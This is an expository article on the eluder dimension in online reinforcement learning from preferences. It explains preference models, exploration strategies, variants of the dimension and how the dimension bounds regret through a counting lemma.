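# The eluder dimension and the gap between data efficiency and computation in online reinforcement learning from preferences

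## What problem is being solved, and what counts as efficient?

Online reinforcement learning from preferences trains a decision-making system using comparisons rather than scores. The system makes two attempts at a task, a person picks the better one, and the system adjusts before its next attempts. Engineers have used the method on robots and game-playing programs, but its best-known use is on language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). "Online" means that people compare the system's latest attempts during training. In the offline version, people compare attempts from a fixed collection before training starts.

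Every comparison takes a person's time, so theorists want to know how few a learner needs. Many of their answers depend on a number called the eluder dimension. *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced it to measure how long a learner can keep encountering inputs whose values its past observations do not determine. When the eluder dimension is small, a learner that explores well needs few comparisons. But nobody can run most of the algorithms in the proofs, and for neural networks the eluder dimension can be exponentially large.

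Better data efficiency could greatly reduce the need for human labels. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, note that InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, learned from about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, far less data than the internet-scale text used to train its base model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Google's Gemma models with an online algorithm that estimates how uncertain the reward is and chooses comparisons accordingly. Using fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline method that used 200,000. They expect a million labels to be as effective as a billion, but this is an extrapolation.

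### One round of feedback

The learner (the training algorithm) acts in an environment in episodes of $H$ steps, where $H$ is called the horizon. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. The full record of states and actions in an episode is a trajectory, $\tau$, and a policy, $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. In each round the learner picks two policies and runs each of them once. A person then picks which of the two trajectories they prefer, so the learner receives one bit of feedback per round and no scores for individual steps.

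To get anything out of that bit, theorists usually assume that a hidden reward function $r^*$ lies behind it. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its steps, and an increasing function $\Phi$, the link function, turns a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

$$\Pr(\tau^1 \text{ preferred to } \tau^0) = \Phi\big(r^*(\tau^1) - r^*(\tau^0)\big).$$

The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and takes $\Phi$ to be the logistic function, $\Phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If one trajectory's reward is higher by 1, the person prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95, and equal rewards give 0.5. So even with a difference of 1, the person prefers the worse trajectory more than a quarter of the time, and the learner has to average out this noise.

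Preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt. The shift doesn't affect which response is best, but it is a problem for any algorithm that searches for the reward function with the highest attainable value, because adding a constant raises that value without changing the fit to the data.

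Bradley-Terry also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because it places all three on one scale. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) works with the preference probabilities directly and assumes only that there is some policy people would prefer to any other at least half the time.

### Language models as a special case

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The environment only appends each token, which is entirely predictable, so we can treat the whole response as a single action. The problem is then a contextual bandit, in which the learner receives a context (the prompt), picks one action, and gets feedback on that action alone. Its choice doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) adopt this view in *Is a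 Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*

The simplification makes the action set very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

Training does not start from nothing, either. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the pretrained or fine-tuned model, and the standard objective penalizes the new policy for moving away from it:

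$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response drawn from $\pi$, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that are rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of this KL regularization. The best policy under the objective has a closed form:

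$$\pi^*_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With a small $\beta$, the policy that training is supposed to find may mostly produce text that the starting model practically never produces. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by 1, and the reference policy writes the better one a million times less often. At $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which still leaves it rarer than the other, at odds of roughly 1 to 45. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the factor to $e^{20}$, which makes the better response about 485 times as likely as the other.

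### Regret, function classes and realizability

Theorists grade a learner by its regret, the total shortfall of the policies it chose against the best policy. With $V^\pi$ for the expected reward of policy $\pi$ and $V^*$ for that of the best one, Wu and Sun define regret over $T$ rounds as

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(2V^* - V^{\pi_t^0} - V^{\pi_t^1}\big),$$

which charges the learner for both of the policies it ran. A learner that stops improving has regret that grows in proportion to $T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead, the average shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, and a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. A regret bound also gives a guarantee about a single finished policy: pick one of the policies used along the way at random, and its expected shortfall is exactly the average regret. Work on language models often skips the running total and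 asks only that the final policy come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best value of $J_\beta$.

All of this requires an assumption about how attempts relate to one another. If the rewards of different responses were unrelated, feedback on one would reveal nothing about the others, and the learner would have to try all $10^{470}$ responses. So the learner starts from a function class, a set of candidate functions for the reward, the preference or the environment's dynamics. The class might contain every linear function of a known list of features, or every function that a given neural network can compute as its weights vary. An analysis that works for any function class is called general function approximation.

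Realizability is the assumption that the true function belongs to the class. It is a strong assumption, and surely not exactly true of human preferences, but most of the proofs need it. It justifies discarding candidates that fit the data badly and assuming that the true function is among those left.

The covering number gives a finite measure of the size of a class, which usually contains infinitely many functions. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a given precision $\alpha$ of one of them. The bounds depend on its logarithm. Russo and Van Roy give the example of a class with $d$ parameters, each between 0 and 1, in which the functions change at most $L$ times as fast as the parameters. The logarithm of the covering number is then at most $d\log(1+L/\alpha)$. For ten parameters, $L=1$ and a precision of 0.01, the cover may need about $10^{20}$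 functions, but the logarithm is only about 46.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that in ordinary supervised learning with a finite realizable class, the squared prediction error scales as the logarithm of the class's size divided by the number of examples, regardless of the number of possible inputs. In online reinforcement learning, the learner's own actions determine which data it collects, so it can keep collecting uninformative data indefinitely.

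### Why the learner has to explore

Foster and Rakhlin give an example with two options, one that always gives a reward of ½ and another that gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise. A greedy learner tries each once and from then on picks whichever has the higher average reward. With probability ¼, the better option gives 0 on its single trial. The learner then never tries it again and loses ¼ on average in every later round.

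For a language model the trap is worse, because the good option may never get even that one trial. Suppose the current policy writes an excellent response once in a million attempts. A learner that draws both responses from this policy will see the excellent one about once every half million rounds, and all the comparisons in between will concern other responses. Collecting feedback on whatever the policy happens to produce is called passive exploration. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved that it can fail badly for Online DPO, a popular method that fits the language model directly to the comparisons so far and then samples the next pair from the result. Even with only two possible responses, for a suitably unhelpful reference policy there is a constant probability that every policy it produces stays at least 1/8 short of the best $J_\beta$ for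 $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. At $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 comparisons.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a learner that has tried option 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, option 2 a thousand times with 400, and option 3 five times with 2. Only option 3 is worth investigating. A greedy learner would choose option 1 forever. Adding some random trials helps, but half of those that go to the other two options go to option 2, which is almost certainly inferior.

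Optimism finds it by scoring each option at the highest value the data still allow. Take the average and add a bonus of one over the square root of the number of trials (the textbook bonus also has a logarithmic factor). Option 1 scores 0.63, option 2 scores 0.43, and option 3 scores 0.85, so the learner tries option 3. If it really succeeds only 40% of the time, then after a hundred trials its score is down to 0.5 and the learner drops it. With a function class, the learner keeps a confidence set $\mathcal{F}_t$, the functions that still fit the data well enough to be the true one, and takes the action

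$$a_t \in \arg\max_a \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}_t} f(a).$$

The learner loses little if the action is as good as the most favorable function predicted, and learns something if it is worse. Russo and Van Roy concede that finding this action may be "exceptionally difficult".

Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling, dates from a 1933 proposal about clinical trials. The learner starts with a prior distribution over functions, updates it by Bayes' rule, draws one function at random from the posterior, and acts as if that function were true. In the test case, it picks the three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the posterior probabilities that each option is the best. The learner only has to find the best action under one function, without searching over a confidence set. But it must be able to draw from the posterior, which for a neural network generally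 means approximating it. Russo and Van Roy's regret bound for the method also holds on average over the prior rather than for every possible truth.

### Two kinds of efficiency

An algorithm is statistically efficient if the number of observations it needs grows only polynomially in the size of the problem, and computationally efficient if its running time does. Wu and Sun also count the questions the learner asks the person, since it can run two policies and then decide that a comparison is not worth asking for.

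Data efficiency and computational efficiency are separate properties, as a commuting example from Russo and colleagues' tutorial shows. In it, the drive to work passes 30 junctions, with two roads leading from each to the next. There are 60 stretches of road and $2^{30}$ routes, about a billion. A commuter who treats the routes as unrelated needs a billion trips to try them all. One who times each stretch has only 60 averages to learn, which removes the statistical problem. She still has to find the fastest route, but shortest-path algorithms can do this without listing all billion. If no such algorithm existed, she would know everything relevant about the roads and still be unable to pick a route in reasonable time.

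Statistical theory does not account for this computational difficulty. Foster and Rakhlin define the statistical complexity of a problem by the best performance that any algorithm can guarantee in the worst environment, no matter how long the algorithm takes to run.

A common compromise is to assume access to a subroutine, called an oracle, and count how many times the algorithm calls it. A regression oracle returns the function in the class that best fits the data, a planning oracle returns the best policy for a known reward and known dynamics, and a sampling oracle returns a response from a language model. Foster and colleagues separately count requests for feedback and draws from the model. Their weaker oracle draws only from the reference policy, which is a mild assumption because language models generate responses by sampling.

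However, an algorithm that makes few oracle calls is fast only if each call can be computed efficiently. With the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward, fitting the reward to comparisons is a concave maximization problem, which ordinary software solves in polynomial time. Wu and Sun describe earlier preference algorithms that must find the pair of policies whose average features are furthest apart in a certain norm. Standard planning methods do not apply to that search, and Wu and Sun consider it unclear how anyone would implement it.

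A guarantee can be useless in two ways. The first is that the bound can be too large. Bounds that use the eluder dimension have roughly the form $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the eluder dimension times the logarithm of the covering number. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret over $T$ rounds cannot exceed $2T$ whatever the learner does. With $d=100$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 1,000, a twentieth of that maximum. With $d = 10^9$ and a million rounds, the bound is about 32 million, while the maximum is 2 million. The theorem is still true, but even a learner that picked its policies at random would satisfy it.

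An algorithm can also have a small bound and be impossible to run. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call their method "statistically efficient", but Wu and Sun list it among several that are intractable despite good regret bounds, even when the states and actions fit in a small table. Some methods of this kind keep a set of all the policies that might still be optimal and shrink it as comparisons come in. With 20 states and 4 actions, that set starts with about a trillion policies.

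## What does the eluder dimension measure?

Russo and Van Roy explain their measure with the example of a politician who is trying to elude a group of reporters. She wants to keep her true position hidden, but each statement she makes must tell them something they couldn't work out from her earlier ones. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

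In the mathematical version, her position is the true function, and each statement gives that function's value at one input. The reporters know which class of functions it belongs to. A statement is new if two functions in the class nearly match on all the earlier inputs but differ noticeably at this one, because then the earlier values do not determine the new value.

### The definition

Take a function class $\mathcal{F}$ and a precision $\epsilon>0$. An input $a$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on the inputs $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if every pair of functions $f,\tilde f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ satisfies

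$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(a_i)-\tilde f(a_i)\big)^2}\le\epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |f(a)-\tilde f(a)|\le\epsilon.$$

Otherwise $a$ is $\epsilon$-independent of them. The $\epsilon$-eluder dimension, $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\epsilon)$, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$, every input is $\epsilon'$-independent of its predecessors.

An input is dependent if any two functions that are close on the earlier inputs are also close at the new one. Closeness on the earlier inputs is measured by the square root of the sum of squared differences. Two functions that differ by 0.1 at each of 25 inputs have a total discrepancy of $\sqrt{25\times 0.01}=0.5$, so they still count as close at $\epsilon=0.5$, but one more such input would push the total above $\epsilon$. This measure suits noisy feedback, where a learner can combine many small differences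 to determine which of two functions is the true one.

The eluder dimension depends only on the function class and the precision. Some other complexity measures for reinforcement learning also depend on the dynamics of the environment, as *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) points out. The eluder dimension's definition includes no learner and no noise. Because it is defined by the longest sequence, it assumes the inputs come in the worst possible order.

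The definition includes the phrase "for some $\epsilon'\ge\epsilon$" because the longest sequence at a single precision can get longer when the precision is made coarser. Consider three functions on two inputs, with values $f=(0,0)$, $g=(1,0.5)$ and $h=(0.1,1)$. At precision 0.05, the value at either input identifies the function, so the other input is never new and the longest sequence has length 1. At precision 0.5, the first input no longer separates $f$ from $h$, which differ by 1 at the second input, so the longest sequence has length 2.

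Taking the largest count over all precisions at or above $\epsilon$ removes this anomaly. The dimension is then 2 at both precisions, and it never decreases as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The regret proof relies on this property because it sums errors of many sizes and bounds them all using the dimension at the smallest size. Li and colleagues call the count at a single precision the "exact" eluder dimension.

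### One good action among n

Suppose there are $n$ actions, and let $f_i$ be the function that equals 1 at action $i$ and 0 at every other action. Add the function $f_0$, which is 0 everywhere. Any two of these functions differ by 0 or 1 at each action, so for $\epsilon<1$ being close just means being equal. With $n=4$, taking the actions in order gives this sequence:

| Action | Values at earlier actions | Two functions that fit them | Their values here |
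|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $f_1$ and $f_0$ | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0 | $f_2$ and $f_0$ | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | $f_3$ and $f_0$ | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | $f_4$ and $f_0$ | 1 and 0 |

Every action is independent of the ones before it, and the same steps work for any $n$. The sequence can't continue past $n$ actions, because any further action would repeat an earlier one and so depend on it. So the eluder dimension is $n$.

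Russo and Van Roy leave out $f_0$ and still give the dimension as $n$, but a strict count without $f_0$ gives $n-1$. If the first $n-1$ actions all have value 0, only $f_n$ remains, so the last action must have value 1 and observing it adds no information. The difference hardly matters for large $n$.

The usual measure for classes of 0/1 functions is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. The VC dimension of this class is only 1, because a single action can have either value but no function in the class equals 1 at two actions.

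Prediction is easy for this class. A predictor that always answers 0, without having seen any data, is wrong with probability at most $1/n$ on an action drawn uniformly at random. Finding the best action is slow because each failed attempt eliminates only one action. If there are 1,000 actions and each is equally likely to be the good one, a learner needs about 500 attempts on average and loses a full unit of reward on each failure.

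Regret gets worse with infinitely many actions. In a companion paper, *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) let the actions be all the numbers between 0 and 1 and draw the good one uniformly. Any algorithm then has expected regret $T$ over $T$ rounds, which is the worst possible. The VC dimension is still 1, but the eluder dimension is infinite.

The VC and eluder dimensions use different notions of dependence. In the VC sense, an action depends on earlier ones if their values could restrict its value. Action 2 therefore depends on action 1, because a 1 at action 1 would imply a 0 at action 2. But the learner usually sees a 0 at action 1, which leaves the value at action 2 open. Eluder dependence requires the earlier values to determine the new one to within $\epsilon$, whatever those earlier values are.

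The covering number also doesn't reflect the difficulty. For a billion of these functions, its logarithm is only about 21, while the eluder dimension is about a billion. The regret bounds must therefore include both quantities.

### Finite and linear classes

For any function class on finitely many inputs, the eluder dimension is at most the number of inputs, because no input can appear twice in the sequence that defines it. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, note that this bound is tight when the values at different inputs are unrelated. The bound is useful for a small table of states and actions, but it is too large to be useful for the $10^{470}$ possible responses of a language model.

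Linear functions can be determined from far fewer values. Suppose $f(a)=\langle\theta,\phi(a)\rangle$, where $\phi(a)$ is a list of $d$ known features and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. With two features, the values at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ determine the value at $(3,2)$, which is three times the first plus twice the second. In general, if we know the earlier values exactly, a new value is undetermined only if its feature vector is linearly independent of the earlier ones. At most $d$ vectors in a sequence can have this property. Russo and Van Roy designed the eluder dimension to extend this idea to nonlinear and approximate dependence.

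When we know the earlier values only approximately, the dimension is of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. The logarithm appears because errors grow in proportion to the input. With a single feature, knowing $f(1/8)$ to within $\epsilon$ leaves an error of up to $2\epsilon$ in $f(1/4)$. Li and colleagues use this to build a long sequence of inputs, each independent of its predecessors, by doubling the input at each step. At $\epsilon=0.01$, with a weight between −1 and 1, the seven inputs $1/64, 1/32, \dots, 1$ form such a sequence. Making $\epsilon$ a hundred times smaller adds only seven more inputs to the sequence.

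For the upper bound, they track how much of the feature space the earlier inputs have covered, using the matrix

$$V=\lambda I+\sum_{j}\phi(a_j)\phi(a_j)^\top,\qquad \lambda=\epsilon^2/4,$$

where the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1. Each independent input multiplies the determinant of $V$ by at least $3/2$. But because the feature vectors have limited length, the determinant after $m$ inputs is at most $\lambda^d\big(1+4m/(d\epsilon^2)\big)^d$. Comparing the two gives

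$$\left(\tfrac32\right)^{m/d}\le 1+\frac{4}{\epsilon^2}\cdot\frac{m}{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $m/d$ and the right side only linearly, so $m/d$ is at most of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the inequality fails once $m/d$ reaches 35. Repeating the doubling sequence along each of the $d$ axes gives at least $7d$ inputs. The dimension therefore lies between $7d$ and $35d$ when all feature vectors up to length 1 are available.

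Osband and Van Roy extended the definition to functions with vector outputs, so it also covers models that predict an environment's next state. For linear maps from $p$ features to $k$ outputs, the dimension is of order $pk$, up to logarithmic factors. For quadratic functions of $p$ features, it is of order $p^2$, because a quadratic function is linear in the $p^2$ products of pairs of features.

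Li and colleagues use parities to show that a class can have a small eluder dimension even if representing it with linear functions requires many features. A parity function takes a string of $d$ bits and reports whether a chosen subset of them contains an even or an odd number of ones. Such functions are linear in arithmetic modulo 2, so the argument from linear independence still applies and the eluder dimension is at most $d$. But representing the parities on 20 bits as signs of linear functions with real weights requires at least $2^{10}=1{,}024$ features.

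They also conjectured that the number of features could grow without limit while the eluder dimension stayed constant. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability*, disproved this for binary classes by showing that $2^{2^{O(d\log d)}}$ features are always enough when the eluder dimension is $d$. Binary classes with small eluder dimension are therefore linear in a weak sense, but the bound is far too large to be useful for running an algorithm.

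### Fixed references and the star number

The original definition allows a different pair of functions at each step. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, hold one member of the pair fixed. They pick a reference function $f^*$, the true one in their analysis, and look for the longest sequence in which each input $x_i$ comes with a function $f_i$ such that

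$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\epsilon^2.$$

As before, they then take the largest count over all coarser precisions. Li and colleagues use the same version and take the worst reference function in the class. The resulting dimension is never larger than the original, and Li and colleagues consider it sufficient for every application of the eluder dimension in the literature.

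For finite classes, the dimension defined relative to $f^*$ can be much smaller than the original one. A function used as $f_i$ differs from $f^*$ by more than $\epsilon$ at $x_i$, so it can't be used again for a later point. A class of ten functions that includes $f^*$ therefore has dimension at most nine. The original definition only prevents each *pair* of functions from being used again, which allows a dimension of up to 45.

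There is also an $\ell_1$ version, which replaces the condition on the earlier inputs by

$$\sum_{j<i}|f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)|\le\epsilon.$$

Under the $\ell_1$ condition, differences of 0.1 use up a budget of 0.5 after five inputs instead of 25. The sum of squared differences is at most the square of the sum of absolute differences, so any sequence that meets the $\ell_1$ condition also meets the usual one. The $\ell_1$ dimension is therefore at most the usual dimension, and the two are equal for 0/1 functions when $\epsilon<1$.

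If we replace $j<i$ with $j\neq i$ in the condition with squares, we get the star number. The value at each input must now stay uncertain even when we know the values at all the other inputs in the sequence, including later ones. The star number comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples from a pool to have labeled. Foster and colleagues extended it from binary labels to real values. It is never larger than the eluder dimension with the same reference function. For the indicator functions with $f_0$, both equal $n$, because each $f_i$ differs from $f_0$ at a single action.

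The two differ for threshold functions. Let the inputs be $1,\dots,n$, and for $i=1,\dots,n+1$ let $f_i(x)$ be 1 if $x\ge i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference is $f_{n+1}$, which is 0 everywhere, and the inputs come in increasing order. At each input $i$, the function $f_i$ is 1 but matches the reference on all earlier inputs, so the earlier values don't determine the value at $i$, and the eluder dimension is $n$. In decreasing order the sequence would stop after one step, because a function that is 0 at input $n$ is 0 everywhere.

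The star number is only 2. If the reference has its threshold at 5, then $f_4$ differs from it only at input 4, and $f_6$ only at input 5, so these two inputs form a valid sequence. Any third input is on the same side of the threshold as one of them. A function that differs from the reference at the input farther from the threshold also differs at the nearer one, so no function can single out the farther input.

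Thresholds also show that a large eluder dimension doesn't always mean a hard problem. If these functions are rewards, action $n$ is optimal under every one of them, so a learner can choose it in every round and have zero regret without locating the threshold, even though the dimension is $n$. Locating the threshold by repeated halving would take about 10 noiseless observations for $n=1{,}000$. The dimension is large only because it allows for an order of inputs that no sensible learner would choose. Foster and colleagues similarly argue that the eluder dimension suits problems where an adversary chooses the contexts (such as prompts), but can give pessimistic bounds when contexts arrive at random.

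### What makes the dimension large for binary classes?

For binary functions, indicators and thresholds are in a sense the only two ways for the eluder dimension to be large. Li and colleagues make this precise with a third quantity, the threshold dimension. It is the length of the longest sequence in which each $f_i$ agrees with $f^*$ at every input before $x_i$ and disagrees at $x_i$ and at every input after it. They proved that, for any reference function,

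$$\max(S,T)\;\le\;E\;\le\;4^{\max(S,T)},$$

where $S$ is the star number, $T$ the threshold dimension and $E$ the eluder dimension.

The lower bound is immediate, since star sequences and threshold sequences are both eluder sequences. The upper bound comes from Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds order in large structures. Take an eluder sequence and draw a point for each of its inputs. For each pair $i<j$, the definition leaves open whether $f_i$ agrees with $f^*$ at the later input $x_j$. Join the two points with a red line if it does and a blue line if it doesn't. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that among $4^k$ points there are always $k$ whose connecting lines all have the same color. If the lines are red, those $k$ inputs form a star sequence, and if they are blue, a threshold sequence. (In the smallest interesting case, six points are enough to guarantee three.)

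The exponential gap between the two sides can occur, since Li and colleagues show that for every $N$, some class has eluder dimension $N$ while its star number and threshold dimension are both at most of order $\log N$. The upper bound fails for real-valued functions, at least with the natural definition of threshold dimension. Their counterexample uses functions that are 0 before some input, $\epsilon$ at that input, and $0.99\,\epsilon$ after it. These functions look like thresholds, but the values after that input are slightly too small to count as disagreements.

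In July 2026, Blondal and colleagues showed that the eluder dimension of a finite binary class is exactly one less than a quantity called the height. Each group of functions in the class has a record, which lists the values on which all its functions agree and leaves the rest blank. The height is the length of the longest chain of records in which each one keeps all the entries of the one before and fills in at least one more. Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski had introduced a version of height shortly before this result, for a topological problem about matrices of plus and minus ones.

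These records are what the reporters know for certain after each of the politician's statements. For the four indicator functions and $f_0$, the longest chain is

$$(\cdot,\cdot,\cdot,\cdot),\quad(0,\cdot,\cdot,\cdot),\quad(0,0,\cdot,\cdot),\quad(0,0,0,\cdot),\quad(0,0,0,0).$$

It has five records, so the height is 5 and the eluder dimension is 4. Without $f_0$, a third zero also determines the last entry, so the chain goes directly from $(0,0,\cdot,\cdot)$ to $(0,0,0,1)$. The chain then has four records and the dimension is 3, matching the strict count of $n-1$.

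Because of this equivalence, results about height also apply to the eluder dimension. Frick, Hosseini and Vasileuski had shown that if coin flips determine the values of $N$ functions on $N$ inputs, the height is almost always at most a constant times $\log N$. The same bound therefore holds for the eluder dimension of most binary classes of this size. But classes chosen for their structure can have a much larger eluder dimension, as indicators and thresholds do, where it is about $N$.

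## How does a small eluder dimension bound regret?

Russo and Van Roy proved their regret bound for the simplest kind of feedback. In each round the learner picks one action $a_t$ and observes a reward $R_t$ equal to $f^*(a_t)$ plus noise. The true function $f^*$ belongs to a known class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions with values between 0 and $C$. The noise has mean zero, and large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Regret is the sum over $T$ rounds of $f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_t)$, where $a^*$ is the best action.

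An optimistic learner loses a lot in a round only if it was very uncertain about the action it chose. Trying that action reduces uncertainty about it and related actions. If the eluder dimension is small, the learner soon runs out of actions it is very uncertain about.

### Keeping the functions that fit

Before each round, the learner finds the function $\hat f_t$ in the class with the smallest total squared error on the rewards so far. It then keeps every function whose predictions at the past actions are close to those of $\hat f_t$:

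$$\mathcal{F}_t=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \sum_{k<t}\big(f(a_k)-\hat f_t(a_k)\big)^2\le\beta_t\Big\}.$$

This is the confidence set. Two functions can both belong to it and still disagree completely about actions the learner has never tried.

The number $\beta_t$ has to be large enough that the true function stays in the set. To see how large that is, compare $f^*$ with some other function $f$, and let $D$ be the sum of their squared differences at the past actions. Expanding the squares shows that the total squared error of $f$ exceeds that of $f^*$ by

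$$D-2\sum_{k<t}\big(f(a_k)-f^*(a_k)\big)\big(R_k-f^*(a_k)\big).$$

The second term is noise of typical size $2\sigma\sqrt{D}$, so once $D$ is much larger than $\sigma^2$, $f$ almost certainly fits worse than $f^*$. Russo and Van Roy show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess error is at least $\tfrac12D-4\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$ in every round at once. But $\hat f_t$ fits at least as well as $f^*$, so its excess error is at most zero, and its $D$ is therefore at most $8\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)$.

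This argument is for one fixed $f$, and $\hat f_t$ could turn out to be any function in the class. The proof therefore divides the failure probability among all of them, which for a finite class gives

$$\beta_t=8\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta).$$

For an infinite class, the covering number replaces $|\mathcal{F}|$, and a small extra term pays for the rounding.

With $\sigma=0.25$, five million functions and $\delta=0.01$, $\beta_t$ is about 10. It does not grow with the number of rounds, so the average squared difference allowed per round shrinks. After 1,000 rounds, a function in the set can differ from the fit by at most $\sqrt{10/1000}=0.1$ in root mean square over the actions tried.

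### From regret to width

Let $U_t(a)$ and $L_t(a)$ be the largest and smallest values that functions in $\mathcal{F}_t$ take at action $a$. Their difference is the width, $w_t(a)$. An optimistic learner picks the action with the largest $U_t$. If $f^*$ is in the confidence set, then

$$f^*(a^*)\le U_t(a^*)\le U_t(a_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f^*(a_t)\ge L_t(a_t).$$

Subtracting gives $f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_t)\le w_t(a_t)$, so the regret in each round is at most the width at the chosen action.

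The best action no longer appears in the bound. Even if the learner has never tried that action, its loss is at most its uncertainty about the action it chose. A greedy learner has no such guarantee. In Foster and Rakhlin's two-option example, it can estimate the value of its chosen option almost exactly and still lose reward in every round.

Thompson sampling has no explicit optimism, but it obeys the same bound on average over the prior. Given the data so far, the function it samples has the same distribution as the true one. Its action $a_t$ therefore has the same distribution as the best action $a^*$, and since the data determine $U_t$, the averages of $U_t(a_t)$ and $U_t(a^*)$ are equal. Adding one and subtracting the other gives

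$$\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f^*(a^*)-U_t(a^*)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[U_t(a_t)-f^*(a_t)\big].$$

When $f^*$ is in the confidence set, the quantity in the first average is at most zero and the quantity in the second is at most the width. The algorithm never computes the confidence set, which appears only in the analysis, so the bound holds for every valid choice of confidence sets, including the tightest. An optimistic learner, by contrast, has to use the sets it is given, and it explores too much if they are loose.

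### How often can the width be large?

The central step is a counting lemma. For any precision $\epsilon$, the number of rounds in which the width at the chosen action exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most

$$\left(\frac{4\beta_T}{\epsilon^2}+1\right)\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\epsilon).$$

The proof counts the separate groups of earlier actions that the current action is $\epsilon$-dependent on, as in the definition of the eluder dimension. This count must be small in any round with a large width, but it must eventually become large if such rounds keep occurring.

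If the width at $a_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$, then two functions in $\mathcal{F}_t$ differ by more than $\epsilon$ at $a_t$. If $a_t$ depends on some group of earlier actions, the squared differences between these two functions on that group must sum to more than $\epsilon^2$. If $a_t$ depends on $K$ groups with no rounds in common, the total is more than $K\epsilon^2$. But both functions are within $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ of the fit, so they are within $2\sqrt{\beta_t}$ of each other, and the total is at most $4\beta_T$ (assuming $\beta_t$ never decreases). Hence $K<4\beta_T/\epsilon^2$.

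Let $d$ be the eluder dimension. We take only the actions from rounds with a large width and sort them in order into $K$ groups, putting each action into any group whose current members it is independent of. Every action in a group is then independent of its predecessors there, so each group holds at most $d$ actions and the $K$ groups together hold at most $Kd$. By the pigeonhole principle, at least one of any $Kd+1$ actions fits into no group, which means that it depends on all $K$ of them. If there were more rounds with a large width than the lemma allows, some action would depend on at least $4\beta_T/\epsilon^2$ groups, which is impossible.

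*Eluder Dimension and Potential Lemma* (Yingru Li, 2021) illustrates the pigeonhole step with linear functions and exact dependence. The learner cycles through the $d$ coordinate directions repeatedly. Each complete pass forms a group that spans the whole space, so after $K$ passes the next action depends on each of the $K$ groups.

In the lemma, the eluder dimension limits how many new things there are to learn, and the factor $4\beta_T/\epsilon^2$ is roughly how many times the learner must observe each one to average out the noise.

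With $\beta_T=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and an eluder dimension of 50, the lemma allows up to $4{,}001\times50$ rounds, or about 200,000, with a width above 0.1. A learner with a budget of 20,000 labels, roughly what Asghari and colleagues used, could therefore have a width above 0.1 in every round without contradicting the lemma.

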